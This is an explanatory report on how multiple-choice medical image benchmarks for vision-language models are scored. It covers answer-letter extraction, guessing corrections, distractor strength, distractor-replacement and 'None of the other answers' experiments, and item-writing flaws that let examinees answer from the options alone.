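# Scoring multiple-choice questions on clinical images by the answer letter, and what the score shows about diagnostic reasoning

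## The questions, the answer letter and how it is scored

A multiple-choice question on a clinical image combines a picture from a patient (a photograph of the skin, an X-ray, a microscope slide) with a few lines of text and a list of possible answers, one of which counts as correct. Medical schools and licensing boards have long used such questions to examine students. AI developers now put the same kind of question to vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. In both cases, the mark depends only on the letter chosen. People quote the percentage of correct letters as a measure of how well the student or model reads medical images and reasons about them, but researchers disagree about how well it measures these abilities.

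Test writers call one complete question, with its image, text and options, an item. The text before the options is the stem, usually a short case description followed by a question. The option that counts as correct is the key, and the others are distractors.

### An example item

Suppose a photograph shows an expanding ring-shaped rash, and the examinee has five options:

- A. Cellulitis, a bacterial infection of the deeper skin
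- B. Erythema migrans, the early rash of Lyme disease, which ticks transmit (the key)
- C. Tinea corporis, or ringworm, a fungal infection
- D. Nummular eczema, which forms itchy coin-shaped patches
- E. Granuloma annulare, a harmless ring of small bumps

The glosses are for the reader, and the examinee sees only the names. This invented item has two possible stems. The long one is "A 34-year-old went hiking in Connecticut in June and noticed a rash two weeks later. What is the diagnosis?" and the short one is just "What is the diagnosis?"

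The photograph, options and key are the same under both stems, and B earns one mark either way, but the work differs a good deal. Lyme disease is common in Connecticut, ticks are active in June, and two weeks is a typical delay between bite and rash, so an examinee who knows these facts has good reason to choose B before looking at the photograph. The short stem requires the examinee to tell five skin conditions apart by appearance.

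### From the reply to the score

To prompt the model, the evaluator's software combines the image, the stem and the lettered options with an instruction about the form of the answer. The template in EvalScope's *mmmu pro*, a documentation page for an evaluation package, includes instructions to think step by step and to finish with a line of the form "ANSWER: [LETTER]". The reply may be several paragraphs long. It might describe the ring, compare ringworm with Lyme disease as diagnoses, and choose a letter at some point.

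A program then has to find that letter, since a large evaluation can produce hundreds of thousands of replies. InfoChartQA's public script, *compare_multiple.py*, was written for a benchmark of charts, but the same procedure applies to medical images. It first searches for a letter in brackets, such as "(B)". If it finds none, it searches for a capital letter with a space on either side. For replies of more than five words, it also searches for the wording of an option, such as "erythema migrans". If it finds several letters, it keeps the last one, since a conclusion usually comes at the end. If it finds nothing, it records "None" and a random number, which cannot match any key, so the item counts as wrong.

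Small choices in such code can change the mark. The function that runs these steps in InfoChartQA first cuts any reply longer than fifty characters down to its last ten. It also supplies no option text, so the search for that text always fails. If the correct answer is B, a long reply that ends "the answer is (B)" gets the mark, but one that ends "the answer is B, erythema migrans." does not, because its last ten characters contain no capital letter. Another script, VLMEvalKit's *cmmmu.py*, keeps the option that occurs most often instead of the last one. If a reply mentions (C) three times while ruling out ringworm and then concludes with (B), this script records C, although the last letter is B.

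Evaluators also disagree about what to do when they can't read an answer letter from a reply. VLMEvalKit picks an option at random. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of college-level questions with images in thirty subjects, did the same. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of six medical image sets, counted such replies as wrong in its broad summaries. They made up 8,267 of its 400,712 replies, or 2.06%. Picking at random would have marked roughly one in five of them correct, raising the average by about half a percentage point.

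Failed extractions occur mostly with weaker models. *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of chest X-ray questions, reports the share of failed extractions for each of eight models. It was 2.37% for LLaVA, whose accuracy was close to blind guessing, and 0.0% for five of the others. Extraction can also fail when the reply contains the right content. *MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a set of difficult medical examination questions, lists this formatting error separately from errors of perception, knowledge and reasoning.

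A refusal ("I cannot give medical advice") has no answer letter either, so the software treats it like any other unreadable reply. On the rash item, it scores zero under one rule and an average of a fifth of a mark under the other. Yue and colleagues examined 150 wrong answers from the model GPT-4V and attributed 3% to refusals and 1% to failed extraction.

Comparison with the key is the simple part. In *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, the rule for one examination set fits on a line: the reward r is 1 if the chosen option equals the key, and 0 otherwise. Exact-match accuracy is the average of these values over all N items:

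accuracy = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

There is no partial credit. On the rash item, choosing ringworm, which can look very similar to the correct diagnosis, gets the same score as choosing cellulitis. A model that gives B, the correct answer, only slightly more probability than C gets the same score as one that gives B nearly all the probability.

The final average also depends on how questions are weighted, which may not be obvious from the score. Yue and colleagues weight every question equally. *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from Japanese licensing examinations, computes accuracy separately for each of eleven health professions and then averages the results, so a question from a small examination counts more than one from a large examination.

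### The main item sets

AI researchers took the format, and often the questions themselves, from medical examinations. Xun and colleagues trace this work from PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, through MultiMedQA, which combined professional examination questions with research and consumer health questions, to tests of ChatGPT and GPT-4 on medical examinations. The best models soon scored too high on text-only examinations for the results to distinguish between them. Zuo and colleagues cite a score of 96% for OpenAI's o1-preview on questions in the style of the US licensing examination. Questions with images were an obvious next step, since licensing examinations already included them and came with official answer keys.

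Pal and colleagues chose four-option questions over long written answers because they take little work to mark, give objective and repeatable results, and resemble the board examinations that doctors already know. They also say the format makes reasoning explicit, which is harder to accept because the accuracy figure depends only on the option chosen, even though their models had to write an explanation for every answer. In *MedBench v5*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026) liken this kind of evaluation to a judge who reads only the verdict, and their benchmark also audits intermediate steps.

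Six question sets come up repeatedly in research on vision-language models. The sizes given below for the two journal series come from the audit by Wang and colleagues.

| Item set | Origin | Items | Options | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM Image Challenge | Online quiz of the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 1,007 | 5 | Photographs, scans, slides |
| JAMA Clinical Challenge | Case quiz of the JAMA journals | 1,621 | 4, rarely more | Photographs, scans, slides |
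| MedXpertQA-MM | Licensing, specialty and radiology examinations; NEJM Image Challenge | 2,000 | 5 | Ten kinds, including scans, slides, photographs and charts |
| MMMU, health part | College examinations, quizzes and textbooks | 1,752 in the test set | Mostly 4 | Scans, slides, diagrams and others |
| VQA-RAD | Clinicians' questions about radiology images | 3,515 on 315 images | Yes/no; some questions take a short free answer | Radiology |
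| ReXVQA | Questions that GPT-4o wrote from radiology reports | About 696,000 | 4 | Chest X-rays |

MedXpertQA-MM takes some of its material from the NEJM Image Challenge, so good results on the two are not fully independent. The sets also differ greatly in how much information they give the examinee. According to Zuo and colleagues, the average question in MedXpertQA-MM is about ten times as long as one in VQA-RAD, roughly the difference between the hiker's story and "What is the diagnosis?" Raw percentages from different sets are not directly comparable, because blind guessing scores half the marks on yes/no questions but only a fifth on five-option ones.

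Exact matching treats every key as certain, so an examinee who picks a defensible answer other than the key scores zero. The keys, however, come from sources of unequal authority. The Japanese health ministry publishes official answers to its examinations, but Xun and colleagues still had to exclude 93 questions that the ministry had withdrawn or left without a usable answer. In ReXVQA, GPT-4o wrote the questions and keys from the radiologists' reports, without the X-rays. An early expert review of 120 of these questions found that 10.8% had more than one valid answer. After Pal and colleagues revised their prompts and checks, a reader study found only two errors in 300 questions.

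### Scores and the people behind the human baselines

The same model can score very differently on different examinations. In results from May 2026, Xun and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the official answer on 93.7% of the image questions in the Japanese physician examination, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did so on 92.3%. On the image questions for occupational therapists, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.5%. Both models date from 2025 and have newer successors.

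In September 2026 Wang and colleagues reported a mean score of 62.63% for thirteen configurations of open models, which anyone can download and run. The mean covers six question sets, including the two journal series, MedXpertQA-MM, and the health part of MMMU. It combines small and large models and is well below the highest reported score.

Comparisons with people are older. In early 2025, Zuo and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1 scored 56.28% on a sample of about 200 MedXpertQA-MM questions, while GPT-4o scored 42.80% on the full set. The human score given for comparison was 45.53%. It was based on answers that the original question banks had recorded from senior medical students and trainees preparing for licensing examinations, and many questions had 500 or more answers.

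This human baseline is low partly because the students had not yet qualified, but also because Zuo and colleagues had used the same recorded answers to discard questions that examinees found easy. The baseline therefore rests largely on questions that people were already known to get wrong. Zuo and colleagues also removed any question that at least one of several small AI models answered correctly in all four attempts. This selection lowered both the human and model scores, by amounts that can't be determined from the final scores. The students also answered the original questions, while the models answered reworded versions. Zuo and colleagues expect this difference to matter little because the rewording kept the clinical content.

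ReXVQA, from June 2025, compares a model with doctors more directly. Three radiology residents, doctors still training in the specialty, answered questions on 200 randomly sampled cases and scored 65.66%, 69.70% and 77.27%. MedGemma, a small Google model with medical training, scored 83.84% on the same cases and 83.24% on the full private test set of about 41,000 questions. Pal and colleagues call this the first time that AI consistently exceeded expert readers of chest X-rays.

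The comparison is too small to support that claim. The published percentages are consistent with 198 scored questions, which puts the model 13 questions ahead of the best resident. If the two scores are treated as independent samples, the gap of 6.6 percentage points has a standard error of about 4 points. The readers' cases also may not represent the full test set well. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL, scored 65.55% on the full test set and 77.78% on the readers' cases, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. Residents are also not yet specialists, although the paper's discussion refers to the best one as a radiologist.

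To get human scores for MMMU, Yue and colleagues recruited 90 college seniors, three for each subject, and gave each of them the thirty validation questions in that subject. The students could use their textbooks but could not search the internet. Their overall scores, which cover art and engineering as well as medicine, ranged from 76.2% to 88.6%. This is a reasonable benchmark for a well-prepared student with a textbook, but it has little bearing on how a practising doctor would do on the medical images.

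### Construct and validity

A construct is the ability a test is meant to measure. For items like the rash, that means reading a clinical image and reasoning from it to a diagnosis. Wang and colleagues define their construct slightly differently, as combining the image, the relevant clinical text and the meaning of the options to select the best answer. Their definition includes choosing from a list, which a doctor seeing a patient does not have.

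Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation of a test score. Wang and colleagues take the idea from the psychologist Samuel Messick (1995). Validity applies to the interpretation rather than the test, so the same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. Suppose a model scores 80% on a thousand items like the rash. It follows almost directly that the model picks the key on about four in five such items. The claim that it recognises rashes from photographs also needs evidence that the photographs made a difference, because Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that leading models scored well on medical image sets with the images withheld. The claim that it can diagnose patients needs much more evidence, because patients do not come with a written summary and five possible answers.

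Whether the hiker's story is a flaw in the item depends on what the item is meant to test. Wang and colleagues note that clinical context can be a legitimate part of one question and an unintended shortcut in another. A dermatologist would ask about travel and tick bites, so the long stem suits a test of diagnosis from picture and history together. But if the item is meant to test whether someone can recognise erythema migrans by sight, "Connecticut in June" gives away much of the answer.

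## Guessing and the strength of the wrong options

An examinee can pick the right letter without knowing the answer. On items with K options, blind guessing earns an average of 1/K of the marks, which is called the chance level. The number of marks an examinee gains by luck depends on what they do when they don't know the answer and on how tempting the wrong options (distractors) are.

### From a score to a share of known items

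In the simplest account, an examinee knows the answer to a share k of the items and guesses blindly on the rest. The known items all earn the mark, and so does one in K of the others:

expected score = k + (1 − k)/K

Turned round, the formula gives the share of known items behind an observed score:

k = (score − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

In an experiment described below, GPT-5 scored 66.3% on 175 five-option items, which is 116 correct letters. The formula gives k = (0.663 − 0.2)/0.8, or about 58%. That corresponds to roughly 101 known items and 74 guesses, 15 of them correct.

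Few examinees guess blindly, though. Someone who can't name the rash in the photograph may still see that it is neither cellulitis nor eczema, and then choose among the other three options. Test designers call this partial knowledge. An examinee who can always rule out two distractors guesses right one time in three, so 1/3 replaces 1/K in the formula and k falls to just under 50%. The same 116 marks would then be about 87 known items and 29 lucky guesses.

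| Distractors the examinee can always rule out | Chance of a lucky mark on an unknown item | Share of items known, for a score of 66.3% | Share of correct letters due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/5 | 58% | 13% |
| One | 1/4 | 55% | 17% |
| Two | 1/3 | 49% | 25% |
| Three | 1/2 | 33% | 51% |

We can't determine from the score alone which row applies. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. With 175 items, the standard error is about 3.6 percentage points for the score and 4.5 for the blind-guessing estimate of k.

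Firm but mistaken beliefs shift the estimate in the opposite direction. An examinee who is convinced that every ring-shaped rash is ringworm cannot get the mark for erythema migrans even by luck. If the examinee gets 10% of the items wrong because of such beliefs and guesses blindly on the other unknown ones, a score of 66.3% implies that k is about 60%, slightly more than the simple formula gives.

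In all these versions, k includes every item for which the examinee has the answer, however they got it. An examinee who recognises the rash, one who relies on "Connecticut in June" and one who remembers the item from a quiz all count as knowing the answer.

### Marking rules that discourage guessing

Examiners have long tried to take the luck out of scores. The traditional correction for guessing subtracts a fraction of the wrong answers, W, from the right ones, R:

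corrected score = R − W/(K − 1)

Blind guessing on five-option items produces about one lucky answer for every four wrong ones, so the number of lucky answers can be estimated from the number of wrong ones. With 116 right and 59 wrong, the corrected score is 116 − 59/4, or about 101 items. This formula gives the same result as the blind-guessing estimate but is easier to compute by hand.

If everyone answers every item, the correction leaves the ranking of examinees unchanged, because a higher raw score always gives a higher corrected score. It is more useful for comparing item sets with different numbers of options. A raw score of 66.3% becomes 58% on five-option items but only 33% on yes/no questions. The correction still assumes blind guessing, so it subtracts too little from examinees who narrow down the options before guessing and too much from those whose wrong answers come from mistaken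 beliefs.

Under negative marking, examiners announce the deduction beforehand and let examinees leave items blank. A wrong answer on a five-option item loses a quarter of a mark and a blank scores zero, so a blind guess gains nothing on average. But an examinee who can rule out two distractors gains a sixth of a mark on average by guessing (1/3 − 2/3 × 1/4). A cautious examinee who leaves such items blank therefore scores lower than a bolder one with the same knowledge. Katherine Baldiga (2014), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, found that women skipped more questions than men under a penalty of this kind, even when they knew the material equally well. The College Board dropped the deduction from the SAT, the American college admission test, in 2016.

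Confidence-weighted marking asks examinees how sure they are of each answer. Tony Gardner-Medwin developed a version for medical students at University College London with three levels of certainty. From the lowest level to the highest, a right answer earns 1, 2 or 3 marks and a wrong one loses 0, 2 or 6. The middle level gives the highest expected mark when the chance of being right is between two thirds and 80%, and the highest level does so above that, so students do best by reporting their certainty honestly. However, the total mixes medical knowledge with skill at judging one's own certainty. Doctors need that skill, but the total alone doesn't show which of the two an examinee lacks.

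*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes a related rule for AI benchmarks. The prompt states a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns one mark, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) marks, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. With t at 20%, a wrong answer loses a quarter of a mark, as in traditional negative marking with five options. With t at 75%, it loses three marks, which is closer to how a hospital might regard a confident misdiagnosis. Exact-match accuracy deducts nothing for wrong answers, so a model that always guesses will on average outscore an equally knowledgeable one that sometimes declines to answer.

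### What makes a distractor work

A good distractor attracts examinees who lack the knowledge but not those who have it. On the rash item with the short stem, ringworm is a good distractor because it also forms an expanding ring. Cellulitis usually spreads as a solid red area, so few people who have looked at the photograph will choose it. Adding the hiker's story to the stem makes ringworm a weaker distractor too, although the option hasn't changed.

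Test designers measure the strength of a distractor by the share of examinees who choose it. Suppose 100 students answer the rash item: 62 choose erythema migrans, 24 ringworm, 9 granuloma annulare, 4 eczema and 1 cellulitis. By a common rule of thumb, a distractor works if at least 5% of examinees choose it. Eczema and cellulitis fall below that threshold, so for most students the item has three real options, and the chance of guessing correctly is closer to a third than a fifth. Designers also look at who chooses each distractor. If the best students prefer granuloma annulare, the key may be wrong or the photograph ambiguous.

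Weak distractors are common in examinations for people. Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed (2009) examined 514 four-option items from nursing examinations in *An Assessment of Functioning and Non-Functioning Distractors in Multiple-Choice Questions*. Only about half of the distractors worked by the 5% rule, and only 14% of the items had three working distractors.

This is the main reason research on human examinations favours fewer options than most medical item sets offer. Michael Rodriguez (2005) pooled 80 years of studies in *Three Options Are Optimal for Multiple-Choice Items* and concluded that one correct answer and two good distractors are usually enough. Dropping a distractor that hardly anyone chooses does little harm, and shorter items leave time for more questions, which makes the total score more reliable. Having fewer options makes each guess more likely to be right, but this matters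 less over a long test because luck evens out. On a test of 60 three-option items, a blind guesser gets 20 right on average and reaches 36 less than once in 10,000 attempts.

The argument from time is much weaker for AI models, which can answer thousands of long questions without tiring. Benchmark designers have therefore added options, and MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, has up to ten per question. Ten options lower the chance level to 10%, but only if the added wrong options are plausible enough to attract guesses.

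The strength of a wrong option, measured on students, may also not carry over to models. *Mind's Eye* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles with no medical content, compares the wrong answers of models and people on items with one designated distractor among three wrong options. If errors were spread evenly, a third would fall on that distractor. The models' share did not differ measurably from a third on either mental transformation puzzles (p = 0.44) or paper folding (p = 0.52). People who answered wrongly chose the distractor more often than that on paper folding (p = 0.014) and, less clearly, on mental rotation (p = 0.073). A distractor built around a typical human mistake may therefore be no more tempting to a model than any other wrong option. The same may not hold for rashes and X-rays, because models learn about common misdiagnoses from medical texts.

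### Replacing the distractors

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft Research, tested how much a model's score depends on the wrong options. The study first appeared in September 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published it under a new title in June 2026. The figures below come from the 2025 text.

The test uses 175 five-option items from the NEJM Image Challenge. Clinicians had agreed that each one required the image, and the team chose items without clues in the text. A typical stem is just "What is the diagnosis?", like the short stem of the rash item. The correct answers are spread about evenly over the five letters, so always answering B would score about as well as guessing at random.

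Gu and colleagues replaced one, two, three and finally all four wrong options in each item with options from other items in the set. They kept the correct answer, shuffled the options and tested the models with and without the image. With all four replaced, the rash item might list erythema migrans alongside a brain haemorrhage, a hernia, a worm infection and a bone disease. In a separate version, they replaced a single wrong option with the word "Unknown".

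| Model | With image: original | With image: four replaced | With image: one "Unknown" | Without image: original | Without image: four replaced | Without image: one "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 90.9% | 71.7% | 37.7% | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 92.6% | 69.7% | 37.1% | 17.1% | 45.7% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 89.1% | 67.4% | 37.7% | 20.0% | 34.3% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 85.1% | 61.1% | 33.7% | 17.1% | 42.3% |
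| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 84.0% | 53.7% | 3.4% | 2.3% | 4.6% |

When the image was included, replacing the distractors made the items much easier. GPT-5's score rose by nearly 25 points, from 66.3% to 90.9%, although the photographs and keys did not change. A model that can tell only that the photograph shows skin can reject a brain haemorrhage and a hernia, and it no longer has to distinguish Lyme disease from ringworm. The correction for guessing cannot remove this effect, as the corrected scores are 58% and 89%. The "share of items known" therefore depends partly on the distractors.

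Weak distractors also hide differences between models. GPT-5 led GPT-4o by 20 points on the original items but by only 7 when all four distractors were irrelevant. Apparently, both models could recognise the broad kind of disease in most images, and the original distractors revealed that GPT-5 was better at telling similar diseases apart.

Without the image, accuracy fell as the distractors became weaker. An irrelevant option is easy to reject only when something else in the item shows that it is irrelevant. When the stem is "What is the diagnosis?" and the photograph is missing, a hernia is as plausible as Lyme disease. With irrelevant distractors, all five options are unrelated diagnoses, and the four models that usually answered scored between 17% and 20%, about the chance level.

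The scores of 34% to 38% on the original items without the image must therefore depend a good deal on the original distractors. Gu and colleagues suggest that models draw on familiar combinations of question and options, on how often certain diagnoses are correct, or on memory of items that are publicly available online. Scores fell to chance when the distractors were replaced, even though the key was still on the list. A model with a strong general preference for diagnoses that tend to be keys should have stayed above 20%, at least where the new options had been distractors elsewhere. The result fits better with models using information in the combination of options. A model may have seen the whole item before and recognise it by its options, or it may use the relation between the distractors and the key, since item writers usually choose distractors that resemble the key.

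Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 33.1%, 29.2%, 24.3% and finally 20.0% as more distractors were replaced. Part of this fall came from shuffling the options, which alone lowered its accuracy to 32.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini improved slightly when the first distractor was replaced, so the decline was less consistent than the paper's discussion suggests.

There is only weak evidence for Gu and colleagues' claim that a single familiar distractor can be enough to cue a correct guess. With one original distractor left, the four models scored between 21% and 27%, against a chance level of 20% with a standard error of 3 points. A shrewd human examinee might score near 50% by noticing that two of the five options belong together and choosing between them.

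Gu and colleagues call the replacement options "irrelevant" in their method but "plausible" in a table caption. The scores support "irrelevant", because options that fitted the photographs would not have raised every model to 84% or more. A few may have fitted by chance, which could explain some of the 16 items that GPT-5 still got wrong. Several of the published percentages for intermediate steps don't correspond to a whole number of items out of 175, so small differences between steps deserve little weight.

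The image-free score can also improve the estimate of guessing at the start of this section. GPT-5 chose the key 37.7% of the time without the image, and this measured rate can replace the assumed 1/5 chance of a lucky mark. The estimate of k for the 66.3% score then falls to (0.663 − 0.377)/(1 − 0.377), or 46%. This is roughly the share of items for which the image supplied the answer, assuming that the items GPT-5 could guess from the text were no easier to read from the image than the rest, and that the model would have guessed equally well when given an unhelpful image.

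### Refusals and the "Unknown" option

Without images, GPT-4o scored 3.4%, or 6 correct letters out of 175, far below the 35 expected from blind guessing. Gu and colleagues attribute the score to frequent refusals. On an item whose correct answer was dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of skin and muscle, GPT-4o replied that it could not view the image and asked for a description. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini chose dermatomyositis, and o3 chose endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining. GPT-4o received no mark for its reply, although it was the most sensible of the five.

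The low score reflects the scoring rule more than GPT-4o's medical knowledge. If all 169 items without a correct letter were refusals, replacing each refusal with a random option would raise the score to about 23%. The prompt also required the models to reply only with an option's letter and text, so GPT-4o had to disobey it to refuse. It did not always refuse. When the image was removed from another item, it chose subdural hematoma, a bleed beneath the skull, but the correct answer was a malformation at the base of the brain.

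Adding "Unknown" as an option lets a model abstain within the format. In the three items that Gu and colleagues print in full, GPT-4o chose "Unknown" once and refused to answer twice when the image was missing, and the other four models never chose it. The models mainly treated "Unknown" as a wrong option they could rule out. Adding it raised scores without the image by about 5 points for GPT-5 and more than 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. o3 lost 3 points, although Gu and colleagues describe an improvement for every model.

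Guessing among fewer options can explain much of the gain. If a model never chooses "Unknown", a five-option item in effect has four options. For an examinee who scores 37.7% by the simple formula, this change alone adds about 4 points, close to GPT-5's actual gain without the image. With the image, it accounts for about 2 points of GPT-5's 5-point gain.

It is unclear how this version was scored. The printed examples mark "Unknown" as the correct answer once the image is removed, which makes sense if the aim is to reward abstention. But according to the notes on the results, all versions kept the original answer key. If so, a model would get zero for answering "Unknown", and the rise in accuracy would show only that the models guessed more successfully.

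Other evaluations give credit for recognising uncertain cases. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a 200-case radiology benchmark with two indices. One measures accuracy, on which Gemini 3.0 Pro came close to human experts. The other combines the reliability of the answers a model gives on its own, the share of cases it handles alone and its success in passing uncertain cases to a specialist. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at identifying which cases to hand over.

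### Replacing the key with "None of the other answers"

In a 2025 study for *JAMA Network Open*, Suhana Bedi and colleagues at Stanford University kept the distractors but replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers" in 100 questions from MedQA, a text-only set in the style of the US licensing examination. A clinical expert then checked that this was the only correct choice, which left 68 questions, according to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*. One of them, reproduced in PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, concerns a newborn's foot. The original correct answer was "Reassurance", and in the changed version the examinee has to reject all the remaining options.

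A model that works out the answer before looking at the list should cope with this. It would find its answer missing and choose the new option. A model that looks for the most familiar pairing of case and answer would tend to pick a distractor. All six models had instructions to reason step by step, according to PcMED Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?*, and all six lost accuracy:

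| Model | Fall in accuracy, percentage points | Net loss in questions, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.8 | 6 |
| o3-mini | 16.2 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.5 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.8 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 36.8 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.2 | 26 |

Scimex's news summary *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* reports that DeepSeek got 6 questions wrong, ChatGPT 18 and Llama 26. These numbers match the net losses in the table, not the total numbers of errors, and the 18 matches Claude's loss rather than GPT-4o's.

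DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which were trained to reason at length before answering, lost the least. DeepSeek-R1's loss is small enough to be partly chance. If six questions changed from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance is about 3%. If seven changed from right to wrong and one from wrong to right, it is about 7%. The larger losses are much greater than chance would produce.

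The losses are harder to interpret, because the replacement changes the task as well as removing a familiar answer. Most medical examination questions ask for the best of the options, so an examinee can answer by comparing them. To choose "None of the other answers", the examinee must decide that every remaining option is wrong, without a better one to compare it with. On the rash item with erythema migrans removed, someone who had correctly preferred it to ringworm must now be sure enough to rule ringworm out. This is reasonable with the hiker's story, but a careful dermatologist might hesitate with only the photograph.

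Item writers sometimes use "none of the above" as filler when they run out of distractors, so a model trained on many such questions may also have learned to avoid it. That would lower its score for reasons unrelated to clinical reasoning. To help separate the explanations, the models' scores could be compared with doctors' scores on the same 68 questions, and with the models' own scores when "None of the other answers" replaces a distractor and the key remains. The "Unknown" test by Gu and colleagues is close to the second comparison. Adding an option that names no diagnosis raised scores in nearly every case, so its presence alone probably doesn't confuse models much. They seem to have difficulty when they have to choose it.

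The results also cover only text questions and models from 2024 and early 2025. The Decoder notes that the test did not include the newest reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini had smaller losses, which suggests that their successors might do better, but two models on 68 questions are a weak basis for predicting by how much.

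## Clues in the wording and order of the options

Some examinees gain marks by noticing how the item writer phrased the options. Pham, Besanko and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance*, call this test-wiseness, the ability to recognise the answer without using knowledge of the subject. The cues these examinees use mostly come from item-writing flaws, which are breaches of standard advice on writing questions.

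### Flaws that give the answer away

The rash item can be rewritten to show the classic flaws. The photograph and the key stay the same each time.

- The longest option is right. Item writers often add detail to the key so that nobody can dispute it. Option B becomes "Erythema migrans, the expanding rash that follows an infected tick bite", and the other four options remain bare names.
- Absolute words mark wrong options. The question becomes "Which statement about this rash is correct?", and the distractors include "It always itches" and "It occurs only in children". Few things in medicine are always true, so the cautious "It can appear before blood tests turn positive" looks right even to someone who has never heard of Lyme disease.
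- The grammar fits only one option. If the stem ends with "The photograph shows an", erythema migrans is the only option that begins with a vowel.
- Only the key has spatial detail. "Erythema migrans around a tick bite" says where the rash is, and the distractors don't.

Other flaws make an item harder without giving clues to the answer. Examples are a stem with no clear question and a negative question such as "Which of these does NOT cause a ring-shaped rash?"

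### Effects on students' scores

Pham and colleagues tested ten flaws by writing 100 pairs of five-option questions, one version with a flaw and one without. In a mock examination, 263 medical students in Adelaide each answered one version of every pair. When the correct answer was the longest option, students averaged 66.2%, compared with 61.9% on the version without the flaw. Implausible wrong options raised scores from 47.0% to 51.5%, and clues from eponyms (medical terms named after people) raised them from 63.0% to 71.3%.

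Only four of the ten predictions held. Negative questions were easier than their positive versions, the opposite of what Pham and colleagues had expected. The evidence on length is fairly weak, because the p-value was 0.047 and one result of that size can easily arise by chance among ten comparisons. Each flaw was also represented by only about ten items.

Flaws are common in real examinations, but many of them make items harder. Downing (2005), in *The Effects of Violating Standard Item Writing Principles on Tests and Students*, asked three raters to check four examinations for first- and second-year medical students. Of the 219 items, 100 broke at least one item-writing rule, and students scored 0 to 15 percentage points lower on the flawed items than on the sound ones. Downing then treated the two groups of items as separate tests. Across 749 results, the pass rate was 86% on the sound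 items and 77% on the flawed ones. The 53% and 47% in the abstract are each group's share of all the passes, not pass rates.

Most of the flaws that Downing found were vague stems, negative questions and options such as "all of the above", which confuse examinees more often than they help them. Downing suggests that as many as 10 to 15% of students failed wrongly because of flawed items, but the design can't establish this because the sound and flawed items asked about different things. Most of the gap in pass rates also came from one examination, in which 85% of students passed on the sound items and 50% on the flawed ones. Downing left out six items with photographs, so the results provide little evidence about questions on images.

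In *The impact of item-writing flaws in multiple-choice questions on student achievement*, Tarrant and Ware (2008) found a different pattern in ten nursing examinations in Hong Kong, where 47.3% of the items had flaws. Counting only the sound items lowered the pass rate from 94.3% to 90.6% but raised the share of students scoring at least 80% from 14.5% to 20.9%. They conclude that flaws penalised strong students more than borderline ones. However, only about half of the items were sound, and a shorter test gives noisier scores, which alone would push more students below a low pass mark and more above 80%.

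*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used AI judges to check twelve text benchmarks against 19 item-writing rules. AI models also tended to be less accurate on items with several writing errors, and discarding the flawed items changed the models' ranking by more than chance would. A count of flaws therefore doesn't show whether a score is too high or too low, because that depends on which flaws the items have and how examinees respond to them.

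### Answering from the options alone

Wang and colleagues looked for cues in six medical image sets with 7,706 items in total. Four are in the table near the start of this report. The other two are AMBOSS, a question bank for medical learners, and MedThinkVQA, a set of cases with several images each.

In their audit, Wang and colleagues first use rules and AI judges to flag possible cues, which remain candidates until later steps support them. They then withhold parts of the item to see whether models can still answer it. Where a safe edit is possible, they remove the suspected cue and compare scores before and after. Medical experts check samples of the edits.

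Options-only accuracy is the score when the examinee sees neither the image nor the stem. Without special preparation for the task, thirteen configurations of open models averaged 29.7%, against a chance level of 22.1%, and GPT-5.4 scored 32.1%. To find out how much information the options contain, Wang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to guess the correct answer from the options. It reached 38.1% on 3,743 items it had not seen in training.

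| Item set | Items in the audit | Chance level | Trained guesser, options only | Items where the key alone is longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedThinkVQA | 720 | 20.0% | 57.8% | 38.5% |
| JAMA Clinical Challenge | 1,621 | 25.0% | 51.7% | 32.1% |
| NEJM Image Challenge | 1,007 | 20.0% | 34.5% | 22.3% |
| MMMU, health part | 1,712 | 26.0% | 33.9% | 15.1% |
| AMBOSS | 646 | 17.2% | 33.0% | 13.3% |
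| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 20.0% | 26.5% | 14.8% |
| All six | 7,706 | 22.1% | 38.1% | 21.6% |

The guesser was trained on nearly half a million records, some of them from other items in the same six sets. It also received the name of the data source and a list of computed features for each option, such as its word count, its rank by length and whether it contained an absolute word. To be in a similar position, a student would need to study thousands of old answer lists and have the word counts printed beside each option. The 38.1% therefore measures how predictable the keys are to a system built to predict them, and ordinary models get less information about the key from the options.

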